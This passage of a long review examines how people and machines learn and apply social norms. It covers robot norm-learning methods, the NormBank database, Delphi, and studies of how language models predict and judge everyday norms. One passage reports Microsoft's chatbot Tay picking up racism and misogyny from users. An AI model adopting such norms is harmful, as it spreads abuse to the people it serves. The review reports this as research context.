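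| Association with abortion | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | −10 × 2 = −20 | −10 × 0 = 0 |
| Bodily autonomy | 4 × 1 = 4 | 9 × 2 = 18 |
| Conflict with Catholic teaching | −5 × 1 = −5 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Verdict | −21 | 19 |

Both people think murder is terrible, but only the first associates it with abortion. Tomasik points out that the multiplication serves the same function as a syllogism (murder is wrong, abortion is murder, so abortion is wrong), but that the model, unlike a syllogism, can add up conflicting considerations.

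But the model has the same weakness as Ramezani and Xu's scores, because an association doesn't record how two things are related. People associate the abolition movement strongly with slavery, so the model would give abolition a score of −20. A negative link would correct the score, but only by recording that abolitionists *opposed* slavery. Tomasik doesn't claim the model is fully accurate, and he mentions another problem. He wants influence to run both ways along a link, but a person's verdict on abortion should not simply overwrite the value she places on bodily autonomy.

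### Does it matter that people learned their norms?

A white passenger boarding a segregated bus in Alabama in 1950 knew at once which seats were for whom. The bus brought the norm to mind, other people followed it, and the community insisted on it, so it met Malle and colleagues' full definition of a norm, but it was unjust. Because people learn norms from their community, a norm coming to mind is fairly good evidence of what the community demands, but it doesn't show that the community is right to demand it.

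One can go further and argue that the way people acquire norms is a reason to doubt them:

1. The norm comes to mind because of what the passenger has learned.
2. If she had grown up elsewhere, a different norm would have come to mind and would have seemed just as obvious.
3. So the fact that the norm seems obvious is no evidence that it is right.
4. Unless she has other evidence, she should doubt it.

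This argument doesn't show that any norm is wrong. Children learn by repetition that 7 × 8 is 56, and a child with a bad teacher might feel equally sure that it is 54. The first belief is still true, and the good teacher's pupils are right to trust their memory because the teaching was reliable. Step 3 therefore follows from the first two steps only with the added premise that people's moral learning was unreliable.

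The psychologist Joshua Greene (2017) argues that good moral intuitions require both representative experience and training in good values. In disputes between groups, he thinks the training is often the problem, because it may only reinforce the groups' differences. The passenger had specific reasons for such doubt, since the people who taught her the norm benefited from it and she had probably seldom heard from those it harmed. But there is no way to check values that is as neutral as checking multiplication by counting, so judging someone's training to be bad requires already knowing something about which values are good.

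According to White, Peter Singer wants to separate the judgments that people owe to evolution and culture from those that have a rational basis. But people also learn how to reason and which arguments to find convincing, so a rational basis does not free a judgment from these influences. If learning a belief were enough to discredit it, the argument from origins would be discredited too, because people judge that argument by standards they have learned.

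Tomasik accepts that his values depend on arbitrary genes and experiences, but he sees no need to give up those values, since without any genes or experiences he wouldn't exist to have them. That may be a good reason for him to go on caring about suffering, but it would equally justify the passenger in going on caring about segregation.

### Correcting norms against each other

Defenders of moral reasoning often reply that people can check each of their norms against the others. The philosopher John Rawls called the goal of this process reflective equilibrium, in which a person has adjusted her particular judgments and general principles until they fit together. The passenger may also believe that people deserve to be treated according to their behavior. The rule about seats conflicts with that belief, so she has a reason to reject the rule, even though she learned both from her parents.

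But the passenger can't learn from the conflict which of the two to give up. Tomasik describes a man who likes meat, begins to think that eating it is wrong and can't bear to see himself as a bad person. He changes his valences and adds new associations until the total comes out positive. His outlook is now coherent, but he reached it by working backwards from what he wanted to do. The passenger could similarly persuade herself that segregation suits everyone. Tomasik also expects people to reach different equilibria depending on which arguments they meet first and what they study. If he is right, coherence isn't enough to identify a single correct view.

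The reply is stronger if people also consider how they learned their norms. If the passenger realises that segregation served to keep one group in power, and she already distrusts rules that people make for their own benefit, she has a reason to give up the rule about seats and keep the principle about behaviour. The argument from origins and the appeal to coherence are stronger together than alone, but they still depend on her having some sound moral beliefs to start with. Someone who sees nothing wrong with one group keeping another down would have no reason to reject the rule because of its history.

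Churchland looks for a check outside the individual. In his view, communities learn from living by their moral prototypes, much as scientists learn from experiments, and institutions such as courts and legislatures preserve those lessons. Flanagan doubts that this amounts to progress. He thinks moral change is more like wandering without direction in response to economic and social conditions.

Churchland's comparison works only if something counts as a failed moral experiment. A physicist's theory fails when its predictions are wrong. Segregation lasted for decades and seemed to work well to many of the people who ran it. Calling it a failure requires counting the harm it did to Black passengers, which is a moral judgment that no theory of networks supplies. Churchland himself writes that an adequate theory of the brain would not be a theory of distributive justice, and that moral and political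 thinkers would still have to work one out.

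## Robots and programs with explicit norms

Programmers who want a robot to follow norms must settle details that a psychological theory can leave open, such as what a norm does once it is active. In 2019 Malle and colleagues turned their six properties of norms into requirements for artificial agents. In their design, prescriptions set the robot's goals, and a stronger demand gives a goal higher priority. Permissions confirm goals the robot already has. Prohibitions make the robot give up a goal if pursuing it would involve a forbidden action or outcome.

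A robot that respects prohibitions by checking every possible plan against every norm quickly faces an unmanageable number of checks. With 1,000 norms and a choice of ten actions at each of six steps, it would have a million possible plans and need a billion checks. Malle and colleagues suggest instead comparing the robot's goal with the prescriptions for the place it is in, which are usually few. If the goal isn't among them, the robot asks someone before going on.

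This assumes that prescribed goals are safe to pursue. Putting a book back on its shelf is a good goal for a library robot, but the shortest route might take it over a reader's foot. The robot still has to check its actions against some prohibitions. Malle and colleagues offer little guidance on choosing them, beyond limiting the contexts in which the robot works.

Limiting the contexts would also make them easier to recognise. Malle and colleagues thought the machines of 2019 could identify objects but not the relations that define a context, such as who is doing what in which role. They therefore recommended starting in places like a nursing home or a cafeteria, where a designer could list the signs of each situation in advance.

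### Representing what a robot doesn't know

A robot that is new to a library also needs a way to represent its ignorance. Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence, does this with two numbers. It divides a total "mass" of 1 among the possible answers to a question, according to the evidence. Some of the mass can go to a set of answers if the evidence doesn't favour any one of them.

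Suppose the question is whether the library forbids talking. The evidence gives a mass of 0.3 to "yes", 0.4 to "no" and the remaining 0.3 to "yes or no", meaning "don't know". The *belief* in "yes" is the mass that directly supports it, 0.3. The *plausibility* of "yes" is all the mass that doesn't count against it, 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Together they form the interval from 0.3 to 0.6, which Sarathy and colleagues use for this prohibition in their library example.

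With an ordinary probability, a robot would have to divide the "don't know" mass between "yes" and "no". With intervals, a robot that knows nothing starts with the range from 0 to 1. If it has asked everyone and found them evenly divided, the interval shrinks to the single point 0.5.

### Updating "no talking in the library"

Sarathy and colleagues' program learns these intervals for one norm frame at a time, a frame being a group of norms with the same context and type. Its evidence can come from a person's answer, a sign or an observed action. For each norm in the frame, a source either endorses the norm, rejects it or gives no information. The program then updates both ends of the interval:

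new belief = p₁ × old belief + p₂ × belief given the new source

new plausibility = p₁ × old plausibility + p₂ × plausibility given the new source

The program weights what it has already learned by p₁ and the new source by p₂. Sarathy and colleagues give no values for p₁ and p₂, so this invented example uses 0.8 and 0.2. A clear endorsement enters both formulas as 1, and a clear rejection as 0.

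A robot enters a library with no information about its norms, so its interval for "talking is forbidden" runs from 0 to 1. It then detects a sign that forbids talking. This raises the belief to 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 and leaves the plausibility at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1. The table continues the example with three more sources.

| Source | Forbidden? | Belief | Plausibility | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
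| none yet | | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| sign | yes | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| student chatting | no | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| second student chatting | no | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| librarian | yes | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

The interval shrinks by a fifth with each source, whether or not the sources agree. Its width therefore shows only how much evidence the robot has, while its position shows which way the evidence points. With fixed weights and plain yes-or-no answers, disagreement doesn't make the final interval any wider, although Sarathy and colleagues write that the uncertainty left at the end reflects imperfect agreement among people.

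Fixed weights also make the latest sources count most. If the robot had met the sign and the librarian first and the two students afterwards, its interval would run from 0.23 to 0.64. A programmer can avoid this by giving each new source a smaller weight than the one before. Sarathy and colleagues also ran their data through the program repeatedly in random orders and got results very similar to those of a single run.

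### What the program learned from people

The test used 30 people's answers, taken from the recognition task, about which actions are allowed in the library and on the jogging path. Sarathy and colleagues chose six actions for each place. Four (running, sitting, walking and washing hands) were the same for both, so the program had to learn that running is allowed on the path but not in the library. As it processed more people's answers, its intervals narrowed around the share of people who said "yes" to each action.

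This is a modest success. The program ended up close to the average of the answers it was given, and the test didn't include new people or new actions. The program also couldn't have confused running in the library with running on the path, because context specificity was built in. It stored the two in separate frames, and the researchers told it which place each answer was about. Unlike a simple count, the program can handle missing answers and sources of different reliability, but the test treated all 30 people as equally reliable.

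### What a robot can't learn by watching

People told this program directly what was allowed. A robot that only watches people has a harder task, especially with prohibitions, because there is usually nothing to see when someone obeys one.

The absence of a behaviour can still be evidence of a norm if people would otherwise be likely to do it. Suppose that 30% of the people in an ordinary public room are talking at any moment. If talking were just as common in the library, and people talked independently of one another, the chance of finding 20 visitors all silent would be 0.7²⁰, less than one in a thousand. The robot could reasonably suspect a norm against talking. The absence of juggling, however, doesn't help the robot judge whether the library forbids it, because people hardly ever juggle anywhere.

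Common behaviour can also mislead a robot. In an example from Malle and colleagues, many people at a beach queue for ice cream and many eat it, but only queuing follows a norm. One clue is that people queue in much the same way but eat in different ways. Another is that everyone would rather be served at once, so each person gives something up by queuing. To use the second clue, a robot has to work out what people want and what they are giving up. It also has to keep track of roles, or it might watch a class and conclude that the teacher is breaking the students' norms.

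Disapproval is clearer evidence, since someone who scolds a queue-jumper reveals the prohibition. However, the robot can learn from disapproval only after somebody breaks the norm, which seldom happens where nearly everyone complies. Praise cannot replace it, because people rarely praise others for standing in line.

Malle and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot a starting set of norms and letting it learn more. Their 2020 paper describes how to collect the starting set. For a robot nursing assistant, for example, they would combine the listing and recognition tasks with training materials, hospital manuals and interviews. A program would then play a game in which it proposes actions for a given context and people correct it. Next, they would test the program in virtual reality, and finally in a physical robot.

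However, people list relatively few prohibitions, so the starting set may have too few of the norms that are hardest to learn from observation. Manuals and the game could supply some of the missing prohibitions, although in the game people can only correct mistakes that the program proposes.

### Learning from what people say

*A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025), a doctoral thesis in computer science, focuses on statements such as "you should help others". People's statements can reveal prohibitions that nobody is breaking, but they may be ambiguous or insincere.

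In Olson's main example, a visitor to an unfamiliar society wants to know whether people there have to wear shoes in public. Her friend Karli, who lives there, tells her she doesn't have to. Karli's answer leaves open whether shoes are optional or forbidden, and Dempster-Shafer theory can assign the mass to both possibilities together, without dividing it between them. Karli was speaking freely, so the visitor considers her 90% reliable. Later, a barista named Demarcus shouts at a customer to put on his shoes. Demarcus's boss had just scolded him, so the visitor considers him only 30% reliable.

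Olson combines the two statements with Dempster's rule, a standard formula that multiplies the masses and assigns each product to the answers the two statements have in common.

| | Karli reliable (0.9): optional or forbidden | Karli unreliable (0.1): don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Demarcus reliable (0.3): required | contradiction, 0.27 | required, 0.03 |
| Demarcus unreliable (0.7): don't know | optional or forbidden, 0.63 | don't know, 0.07 |

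The rule discards the contradiction and divides everything else by the remaining 0.73. "Optional or forbidden" then has a belief of 0.86 and a plausibility of 0.96. The midpoint, 0.91, is above Olson's threshold of 0.9 for accepting a conclusion, so the visitor concludes that the society doesn't require shoes. If she had considered Demarcus 40% reliable, the midpoint would have been 0.89, and she would have reached no conclusion. Olson admits that the threshold is arbitrary.

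A larger problem arises when a community is divided. Suppose that 12 people say shoes are not required and eight say they are, each with a reliability of 50%. Dempster's rule gives "not required" a belief of 0.94, although 40% of the people disagree. This happens because the rule treats contradictory statements as a sign that somebody is unreliable, even if both speakers sincerely report their own views. After enough answers in these proportions, Sarathy and colleagues' program would end up near 0.6 if it weighted them equally. This describes a divided community better, although the program can't represent Karli's ambiguous statement as neatly.

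A robot also needs a way to estimate the reliabilities. Olson proposes that a listener estimates them by asking herself how often she would speak truthfully in the same situation. This might work for a person who has had an angry boss, but a new robot has no such experience, which Olson acknowledges is a serious problem for artificial agents.

### Should a robot adopt the norms it learns?

A robot could learn a community's norms correctly and still do harm by following them. In Olson's example, Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay within a day because the bot had learned racism and misogyny from people on Twitter.

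Olson argues that this danger affects every method that learns norms only from other people. A machine trained this way may learn that harming people is wrong, but only by luck, because different teachers could have taught it the opposite. Olson compares the machine to a gullible man whose friends tell him, as a joke, that the moon is made of cheese. Even if it were, the man wouldn't have known it, because he would have believed whatever his friends told him.

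Olson's remedy is to give the machine moral axioms, such as a prohibition on harming others, and have it test new norms against them. For instance, the machine would combine the axioms with facts about the world to work out that drunk driving is wrong, without a separate rule against it. Olson implemented the theory in a program and reports that three evaluations showed improved social and moral competence.

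Olson says openly that the argument assumes objective moral truths. Even if they exist, luck remains a problem, because a different programmer could have given the machine different axioms and it would have accepted those too. Olson defends the axioms as intuitions that people can know without deriving them from anything else. That may justify the programmer's confidence in them, but it doesn't give the machine any way to check them. The practical case for axioms is stronger, because they would make it harder for malicious users to retrain a machine, as long as its programmers had chosen them well.

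### When norms conflict

Some apparent conflicts arise because people change their minds. In another of Olson's examples, someone says "do not cook vegetables" and later says "you must help me cook vegetables". In Olson's system, helping is now required but cooking peppers alone is still forbidden. The system uses a hierarchy of actions in which cooking peppers is a kind of cooking vegetables. Prohibitions pass down the hierarchy to more specific actions, and obligations pass up to more general ones. When two instructions contradict each other, the later one takes precedence.

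This doesn't help when both norms are still in force. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) have the robot obey as many important norms as possible and minimise the penalty for breaking the rest. They write norms in temporal logic, a formal language that can state that something must always hold or must eventually happen. According to Malle and colleagues, the penalty is larger for stronger norms and for longer violations. The robot plans with probabilities because its actions can fail, and it keeps trying to follow its norms after bad luck. Kasenberg and Scheutz report reasonable behaviour in four vacuum-cleaning scenarios.

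In this invented example, a robot vacuum cleaner in a library has to remove a mess, but it must not make noise while someone is reading. Each minute of noise adds a penalty of 1. The only reader will leave in ten minutes. Cleaning takes three minutes, and the mess still counts as a violation during that time.

| Mess | Cost of mess per minute | Total if it cleans now | Total if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
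| broken glass | 5 | 3 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 18 | 13 × 5 = 65 |
| crumbs | 0.2 | 3 × 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 3.6 | 13 × 0.2 = 2.6 |
| crumbs | 0.4 | 3 × 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 4.2 | 13 × 0.4 = 5.2 |

The robot should clean up the glass at once. The decision about the crumbs depends on whether their penalty is 0.2 or 0.4 per minute, although both values make crumbs less serious than noise. The robot therefore needs a measure of how much stronger one norm is than the other, not just a ranking. Malle's strength ratings support only a ranking, so a designer would have to find the penalties another way, perhaps by asking library users how many minutes of noise they would accept to get rid of the crumbs.

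### NormBank

The programs described so far handle a few norms in a few places. In *NORMBANK*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) tried to cover everyday life with a database of about 155,000 norms. Each entry specifies a behaviour, a setting such as a restaurant, and further conditions, which can concern the environment (time of day, country), a person's role (waiter, customer), their attributes (age, religion) or what else they are doing.

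Ziems and colleagues started from the behaviour instead of the situation. They gave paid workers in the United States a setting and a behaviour and asked when people there would find the behaviour expected, okay or unexpected. For instance, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected from the dentist or from a patient who is checking in. Many of the roles and behaviours came from GPT-3, a language model.

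Conditions can interact in ways that are hard to predict from each condition alone. People usually accept a waiter drinking soda, and they usually accept drinking soda while working, but they don't accept a waiter drinking soda while working. Adding up the associations of "waiter", "soda" and "working" wouldn't capture this interaction.

NormBank's label "expected" covers both what people are obliged to do and what they are very likely to do. Café customers usually drink coffee, for example, but nobody demands it. Under Malle and colleagues' definition, this is a habit rather than a norm, so many of NormBank's 155,000 entries may not be norms.

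Ziems and colleagues used NormBank to train and test language models that were modest even by 2023 standards. The best classifier chose the right label for 75% of unfamiliar combinations of setting and behaviour. Training a model on NormBank first raised its accuracy on a test of moral dilemmas from 64% to 71%, but raised it by only 0.4 percentage points on a test about moral anecdotes.

In a harder task, models had to supply the conditions that would make a given label correct. Human judges then rated the resulting situations.

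| Source of the conditions | Rated correct |
|---|---|
| BART, trained on NormBank | 46% |
| NormBank's human-written entries | 55% |
| GPT-3, given only a few examples | 61% |

The human-written entries scored low partly because the workers had different backgrounds. One worker wrote that Cambodians honour their ancestors at Cambodian New Year, and another, apparently unfamiliar with the custom, marked this as unexpected. GPT-3 did best without any training on the database, an early sign that a general language model might supply such norms itself. However, its answers tended to describe more typical situations, whereas NormBank was meant to cover the unusual ones.

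### Where does a context end?

Someone has to specify the context for both NormBank and the program by Sarathy and colleagues. A robot that treats a library with a café in one corner as a single context may silence people at the café tables, while a robot that treats it as two has to learn the café's norms from scratch and decide where the café begins. Adding conditions makes the description of a context more precise, but Ziems and colleagues concede that some situations can't reasonably be written as a list of conditions.

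Arnold and Scheutz (2022), in *Extended Norms*, argue that people and robots may have to negotiate what counts as a normative context. They draw on the philosophical idea of the extended mind, which holds that thinking can include things outside the head, such as a notebook. Similarly, they treat a norm as partly supported by outside cues and by what people and robots do together. On this view, a robot unsure about the café could watch where visitors start to talk, or ask the staff and revise its plan.

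A robot can also follow a listed norm but defeat its purpose. Suppose a library robot obeys "no talking" by flashing a bright light whenever it wants a reader's attention. It follows the norm as written, but readers still can't concentrate. If a programmer added "no flashing lights", the robot might start tapping people on the shoulder. A robot that knew the norm's purpose could rule out all three. But purposes are vaguer than norms, and the same norm can have several. Silence in a library also protects people's privacy, for example, and a silent robot might still violate that by displaying what someone has borrowed.

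Negotiation could help here too, but the robot must first detect that its norm may not fit the situation, and a robot that is bad at recognising contexts will often fail to do so. It would also need a way to ask questions without disturbing the readers.

### Lists, hierarchies and networks

In a 2019 paper, Malle and colleagues drew prescriptions for behavior in a library as a network, based on what people listed, with larger circles for norms that more people mentioned. But they expect such a network to be hard to build into a machine. None of the other systems passes activation from one norm to another.

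| System | How it organises norms | Links between norms |
|---|---|---|
| Sarathy and colleagues | by context and type | possible in the data format, but not part of the reported results |
| Kasenberg and Scheutz | as logical formulas with costs | none |
| NormBank | by behaviour, setting and conditions | none |
| Olson | by action and context | indirect, through the hierarchy of actions |

Ziems and colleagues matched over 90% of NormBank's settings, roles and other categories to ConceptNet, a semantic network of words and phrases. These links connect the concepts that describe a situation, such as "waiter" and "restaurant", but not the norms themselves.

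Olson's system comes closest to a network of norms, but it more closely resembles Collins and Quillian's 1969 tree, in which robins have wings because they are birds. In Olson's system, a rule against cooking vegetables also forbids cooking peppers, because peppers are vegetables. People could make the same inference in an experiment. If thinking about "don't cook vegetables" made someone quicker to recognise that she mustn't cook peppers, that would not necessarily mean the two norms were linked in her memory.

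## Language models: which norms does context call up?

GPT-3 was better than a model trained on NormBank at supplying the conditions under which a norm holds, although it had no built-in database of norms. GPT-3 is a language model, a distributed network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. It can write answers by predicting one word after another, and developers usually train such models further so that people find the answers useful.

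Language models are not designed with nodes for norms or links between them, though training might produce something similar. If their judgments still depend on context as people's do, then a model doesn't need a designed norm network to show that dependence.

### A "moral direction" in BERT

A language model represents a sentence as a long list of numbers, which is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for a line through this space along which actions run from wrong to right. They turned verbs such as "steal", "lie" and "help" into questions such as "Should I lie?", gave these to BERT and found the direction in which the resulting points varied most. A phrase's moral score is its position along that direction:

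score = u · m

Here u is the list of numbers for the phrase and m is the direction, which accounted for about 26% of the variation among the points. Schramowski and colleagues report that the scores correlate strongly with people's opinions. BERT processes a phrase as a whole, so "kill time" does not have to score badly just because "kill" does. This avoids the averaging that kept Ramezani and Xu's association model from representing context. But BERT gave having a gun a negative score in different contexts, including self-defence.

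To check that context matters to people too, the researchers asked 29 students 117 yes-or-no questions about actions such as "kill" and "kill time". They measured how far adding words moved the share of "yes" answers in either direction, and found that these distances were significantly above zero. But distances can't be negative, so even random changes would have put them above zero, and the test could hardly have failed. The reported test statistic, 2278, is the maximum possible for 67 nonzero distances (67 × 68 / 2). Context surely does matter to people, although "kill time" changes the meaning of the verb more than the situation.

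### Delphi and its critics

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a model called Delphi directly on moral judgments from a collection of 1.7 million, which paid workers had made about everyday situations. Delphi called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. The last two examples both mention a child, so the model had to use the purpose of the killing to tell them apart.

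On new examples from the same collection, Delphi gave the right judgment 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. Part of that gap probably exists because Delphi was trained on the same kind of example and GPT-3 was not. A few striking pairs are not enough to tell how often an added detail moves the judgment in the wrong direction. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi has biases and inconsistencies.

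In 2022, Zeerak Talat and colleagues criticised the idea of a model that passes moral judgment on whatever situation someone types in. Jiang and colleagues defend Delphi as descriptive, meaning it predicts what people would say. They compare this approach to the half of Rawls's method that starts from ordinary judgments, and accept that principles of justice must sometimes overrule those judgments. This defence is reasonable for the research but less so for the public demonstration, which received over four million queries. Someone who reads "it's wrong" will probably take it as a verdict rather than a prediction of what people would say.

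### Thirty-seven behaviours in fifteen situations

Later models predict such judgments well without special training. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 combinations, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. For each combination, about 40 Americans had rated how appropriate the behaviour was, from 0 to 9. The researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating. Its estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the averages and were closer to them than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. In a second study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates were closer than the ratings of 98.7% of participants. The figure was 97.8% for GPT-5 and 96.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.

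The comparison favours the models because they predicted the average rating, while people gave their own. A participant who thinks swearing in a bar is fine, but knows that most people disagree, is scored as less accurate for answering honestly. Strimling and colleagues reply that people giving such ratings are mostly reporting a shared norm. Asking people to predict the average as well would settle the matter.

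A model could also be quite accurate overall without using context-specific norms, by learning how acceptable each behaviour is on average and how permissive each place is. In this invented example, each predicted rating is the behaviour average + place average − overall average.

| Behaviour and place | People's rating | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| shouting, library | 1 | 3.25 |
| shouting, stadium | 8 | 5.75 |
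| whispering, library | 8 | 5.75 |
| whispering, stadium | 6 | 8.25 |

The prediction reverses the library's main norm by making whispering more appropriate in the stadium than in the library. GPT-4.5's 89% doesn't separate knowledge of averages from knowledge of such combinations. Some of the model's largest errors involve combinations. It rated reading in church 2.73, while people rated it 6.43, and it rated reading in class 5.29, while people rated it 7.89. A better test would subtract the prediction from every rating and measure how well the model estimates what remains.

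### Ninety societies

The models do much worse at predicting how norms differ between countries. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used ratings of 150 scenarios (15 behaviours in 10 situations) by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. They asked four models to estimate each society's average ratings. The table shows the size of the differences the models predicted between societies, as a fraction of the real differences, and how well the models identified which societies were more accepting of a given scenario.

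| Model | Size of differences | Average correlation with survey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raised the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40. Within a society, the models spread their ratings more widely than people did, so they were not generally reluctant to give extreme answers. When the prompt didn't name a society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to those they gave for the United States. Asking in the local language helped a little. None of the models reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

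The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Across the 15 behaviours, their accuracy correlated at 0.88 with how often objectors called the behaviour vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more about cultural differences of this kind. Word associations also seem to contain more about smoking and abortion than about norms people rarely discuss.

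### Adding a reason to break a rule

Changing the place is only one way of changing the context. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which they had to choose between following and breaking a moral rule. In new versions of each dilemma, the researchers spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family or friends. They measured how much more often a model then chose to break the rule:

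shift = P(break rule, new version) − P(break rule, original)

Most of the models' shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas, people's answers shifted by similar amounts. Closeness to the victim had the largest effect on people (12.2 points), followed by suffering (10.5) and benefits (8.3), while the models on average responded most to benefits and least to closeness.

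Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily shift their judgments as people did. Among the best-matched models from six developers, GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas, and its shifts correlated with theirs at 0.28 to 0.50. OpenHermes, a small older model, agreed on only 35%, yet its shifts correlated at up to 0.61. With only 20 dilemmas, though, the true correlation behind a measured 0.4 could easily be anywhere from zero to 0.7.

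Sauter and Schirmer did not test irrelevant additions, such as the colour of the victim's coat, and they list this as a limitation. They cite research that found that rewording or reformatting a question can change a model's moral judgment. They averaged over three ways of asking the question and both orders of the answers, which removes that problem for the question but not for the added sentences. All the additions were also meant to favour breaking the rule, so a model that became more permissive whenever a dilemma got longer would look sensitive to context in this test.

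### Learning the norms of an unfamiliar group

People who join a new workplace learn its norms from what others do and disapprove of. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this with norms too arbitrary to have appeared in their training text. One norm was to write "brimble" instead of "because". A small model, Gemma 3 4B, discussed exam questions with two copies of GPT-5 nano, which refused to share their answers if Gemma broke the norm.

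A record of the last ten discussions was not enough for the newcomer to learn the norms. Switching to a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, made little difference. Adding a component that looked for a norm and edited the newcomer's messages to fit it improved performance, although the results varied a lot between norms.

Wynn and colleagues then gave the group some irrelevant habits. In one case, the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the others also used a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer's component concluded that all four were required. Copying everything is a sensible precaution when it has no downside, but the models continued even when the researchers penalised it. A robot that watched people at a beach and concluded that eating ice cream was compulsory would be making the same mistake. *NormGym* (2026) reports a similar mistake in another setting. After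 interacting with others, models often stated the real norm along with rules they had no evidence for, and Claude Opus 5 frequently stated four or more rules.

Language models can follow a local norm more often when the prompt mentions that one might apply. *LoSoNA* (2026) contains 38 group chats in which a model has to fit in with a local norm. This hint raised the average success rate from 33.2% to 46.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 gained a lot, but some other models did not.

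### Do models judge morality separately?

Researchers can't tell from a model's correct answers whether it processes theft and bad manners differently internally. They can investigate this by removing parts of the model, which they can't do with people. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied 14 small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

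Suppose a part of the model affects whether it completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong". That part might respond to moral content, to any judgment of conduct against a norm, or only to the word "morally". To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a few words, with one phrase better than the other by some standard.

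| Standard | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| moral | comforting a crying child | mocking a crying child |
| etiquette | greeting the host of a party | avoiding the host |
| prudence | inspecting the tent before a trip | forgetting the tent |

Other pairs concerned taste or evidence, and some were descriptive, such as those about a good or bad harvest. Five people who didn't know the intended categories checked the pairs. The final set had 80 moral pairs, 107 pairs about other norms and 40 descriptive ones. Each phrase appeared once before "is morally" and once before "is". A model's preference was how much more its probabilities favored words like "good" over words like "bad" after the better version than after the worse one.

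The researchers looked for the attention heads behind this preference, the components that bring information from earlier words to later ones. A model has hundreds of them. To test a head, the researchers ran the model on the worse phrase but copied in that head's output from the better phrase. If this made the model's judgment of "mocking a crying child" less harsh, the head had contributed to that judgment. Using an earlier set of 73 moral pairs and 32 descriptive ones, they picked the ten heads in each model that seemed most specific to morality.

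Almost every head had seemed somewhat moral in this search, because moral prompts produced larger effects everywhere. Liga and colleagues therefore compared shares:

share = size of a head's effect ÷ total size of all heads' effects

Suppose (with invented numbers) that the effects of all heads add up to 0.50 on a moral pair and 0.30 on an etiquette pair, and that the ten chosen heads contribute 0.10 and 0.06, respectively. The ten heads have a larger effect on the moral pair, but they account for 20% of the total on each.

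The new pairs gave nearly that result. The chosen heads' share for moral pairs, divided by their share for other norms, was 1.00 when the prompt ended in "is morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 when it ended in "is" (0.84 to 0.96). So the heads chosen as moral contributed about as much to judgments about manners or prudence as to moral judgments.

The researchers then removed the ten heads by replacing their output with its average. The table shows how much of the models' preference disappeared, as medians over the 14 models.

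| Prompt ends in | Moral pairs | Other norms |
|---|---|---|
| "is morally" | 23% | 28% |
| "is" | 18% | 21% |

Removing ten random heads typically took away about 1%. On 400 short scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark that other researchers wrote, removing the chosen heads took away 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios.

Without the word "morally", the heads contributed as much to pairs such as winning or losing a raffle, where something good or bad happens to a person but nobody has done anything wrong. The heads were therefore not specific to norms, and they seem to be part of a general process for telling good from bad.

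### One process for judging, but one store?

Liga and colleagues found that the same mechanism handles moral and non-moral norms. This bears on whether moral knowledge has its own store, but it doesn't settle the question, because one mechanism could draw on separate stores.

The models did contain information about which standard applied. When asked to complete a phrase with "is a matter of", they matched the annotators' choice of standard 81 to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. That information also had a small effect on judgment. In seven of the eight smallest models, removing the internal direction associated with moral words weakened moral preferences by 2 to 11% and affected other preferences less or not at all.

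The researchers trained a simple program to identify the standard from the output of the ten chosen heads, and it was right 83% of the time. It did equally well with ten random heads, so the information seems to be distributed across a network rather than held in a separate moral store.

Human moral judgment may be organised differently. The models learned from text in which people use "good" and "wrong" for theft, soup and arguments alike, and this could be enough to produce a shared process. One result hints at this explanation, because when the models chose between "Option A" and "Option B" without using any evaluative words, the ten heads mattered more than every random set in only about half of the models. People also feel guilt and anger, and have been punished for some violations and laughed at for others. Liga and colleagues take no position on whether human moral judgment is separate.

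The study shows how small models judge mocking a child. Because its pairs were not designed to move the same action between places, it does not show how the word "library" would change the models' judgment of shouting.

### Testing whether the right norms come up

Researchers could use the human model to test language models the way Malle and colleagues tested people. For example, they could ask a language model to list the norms of a library and compare its list with people's lists. None of the studies above does this. Strimling and colleagues come closest, but they named each behaviour, so the model didn't have to generate it.

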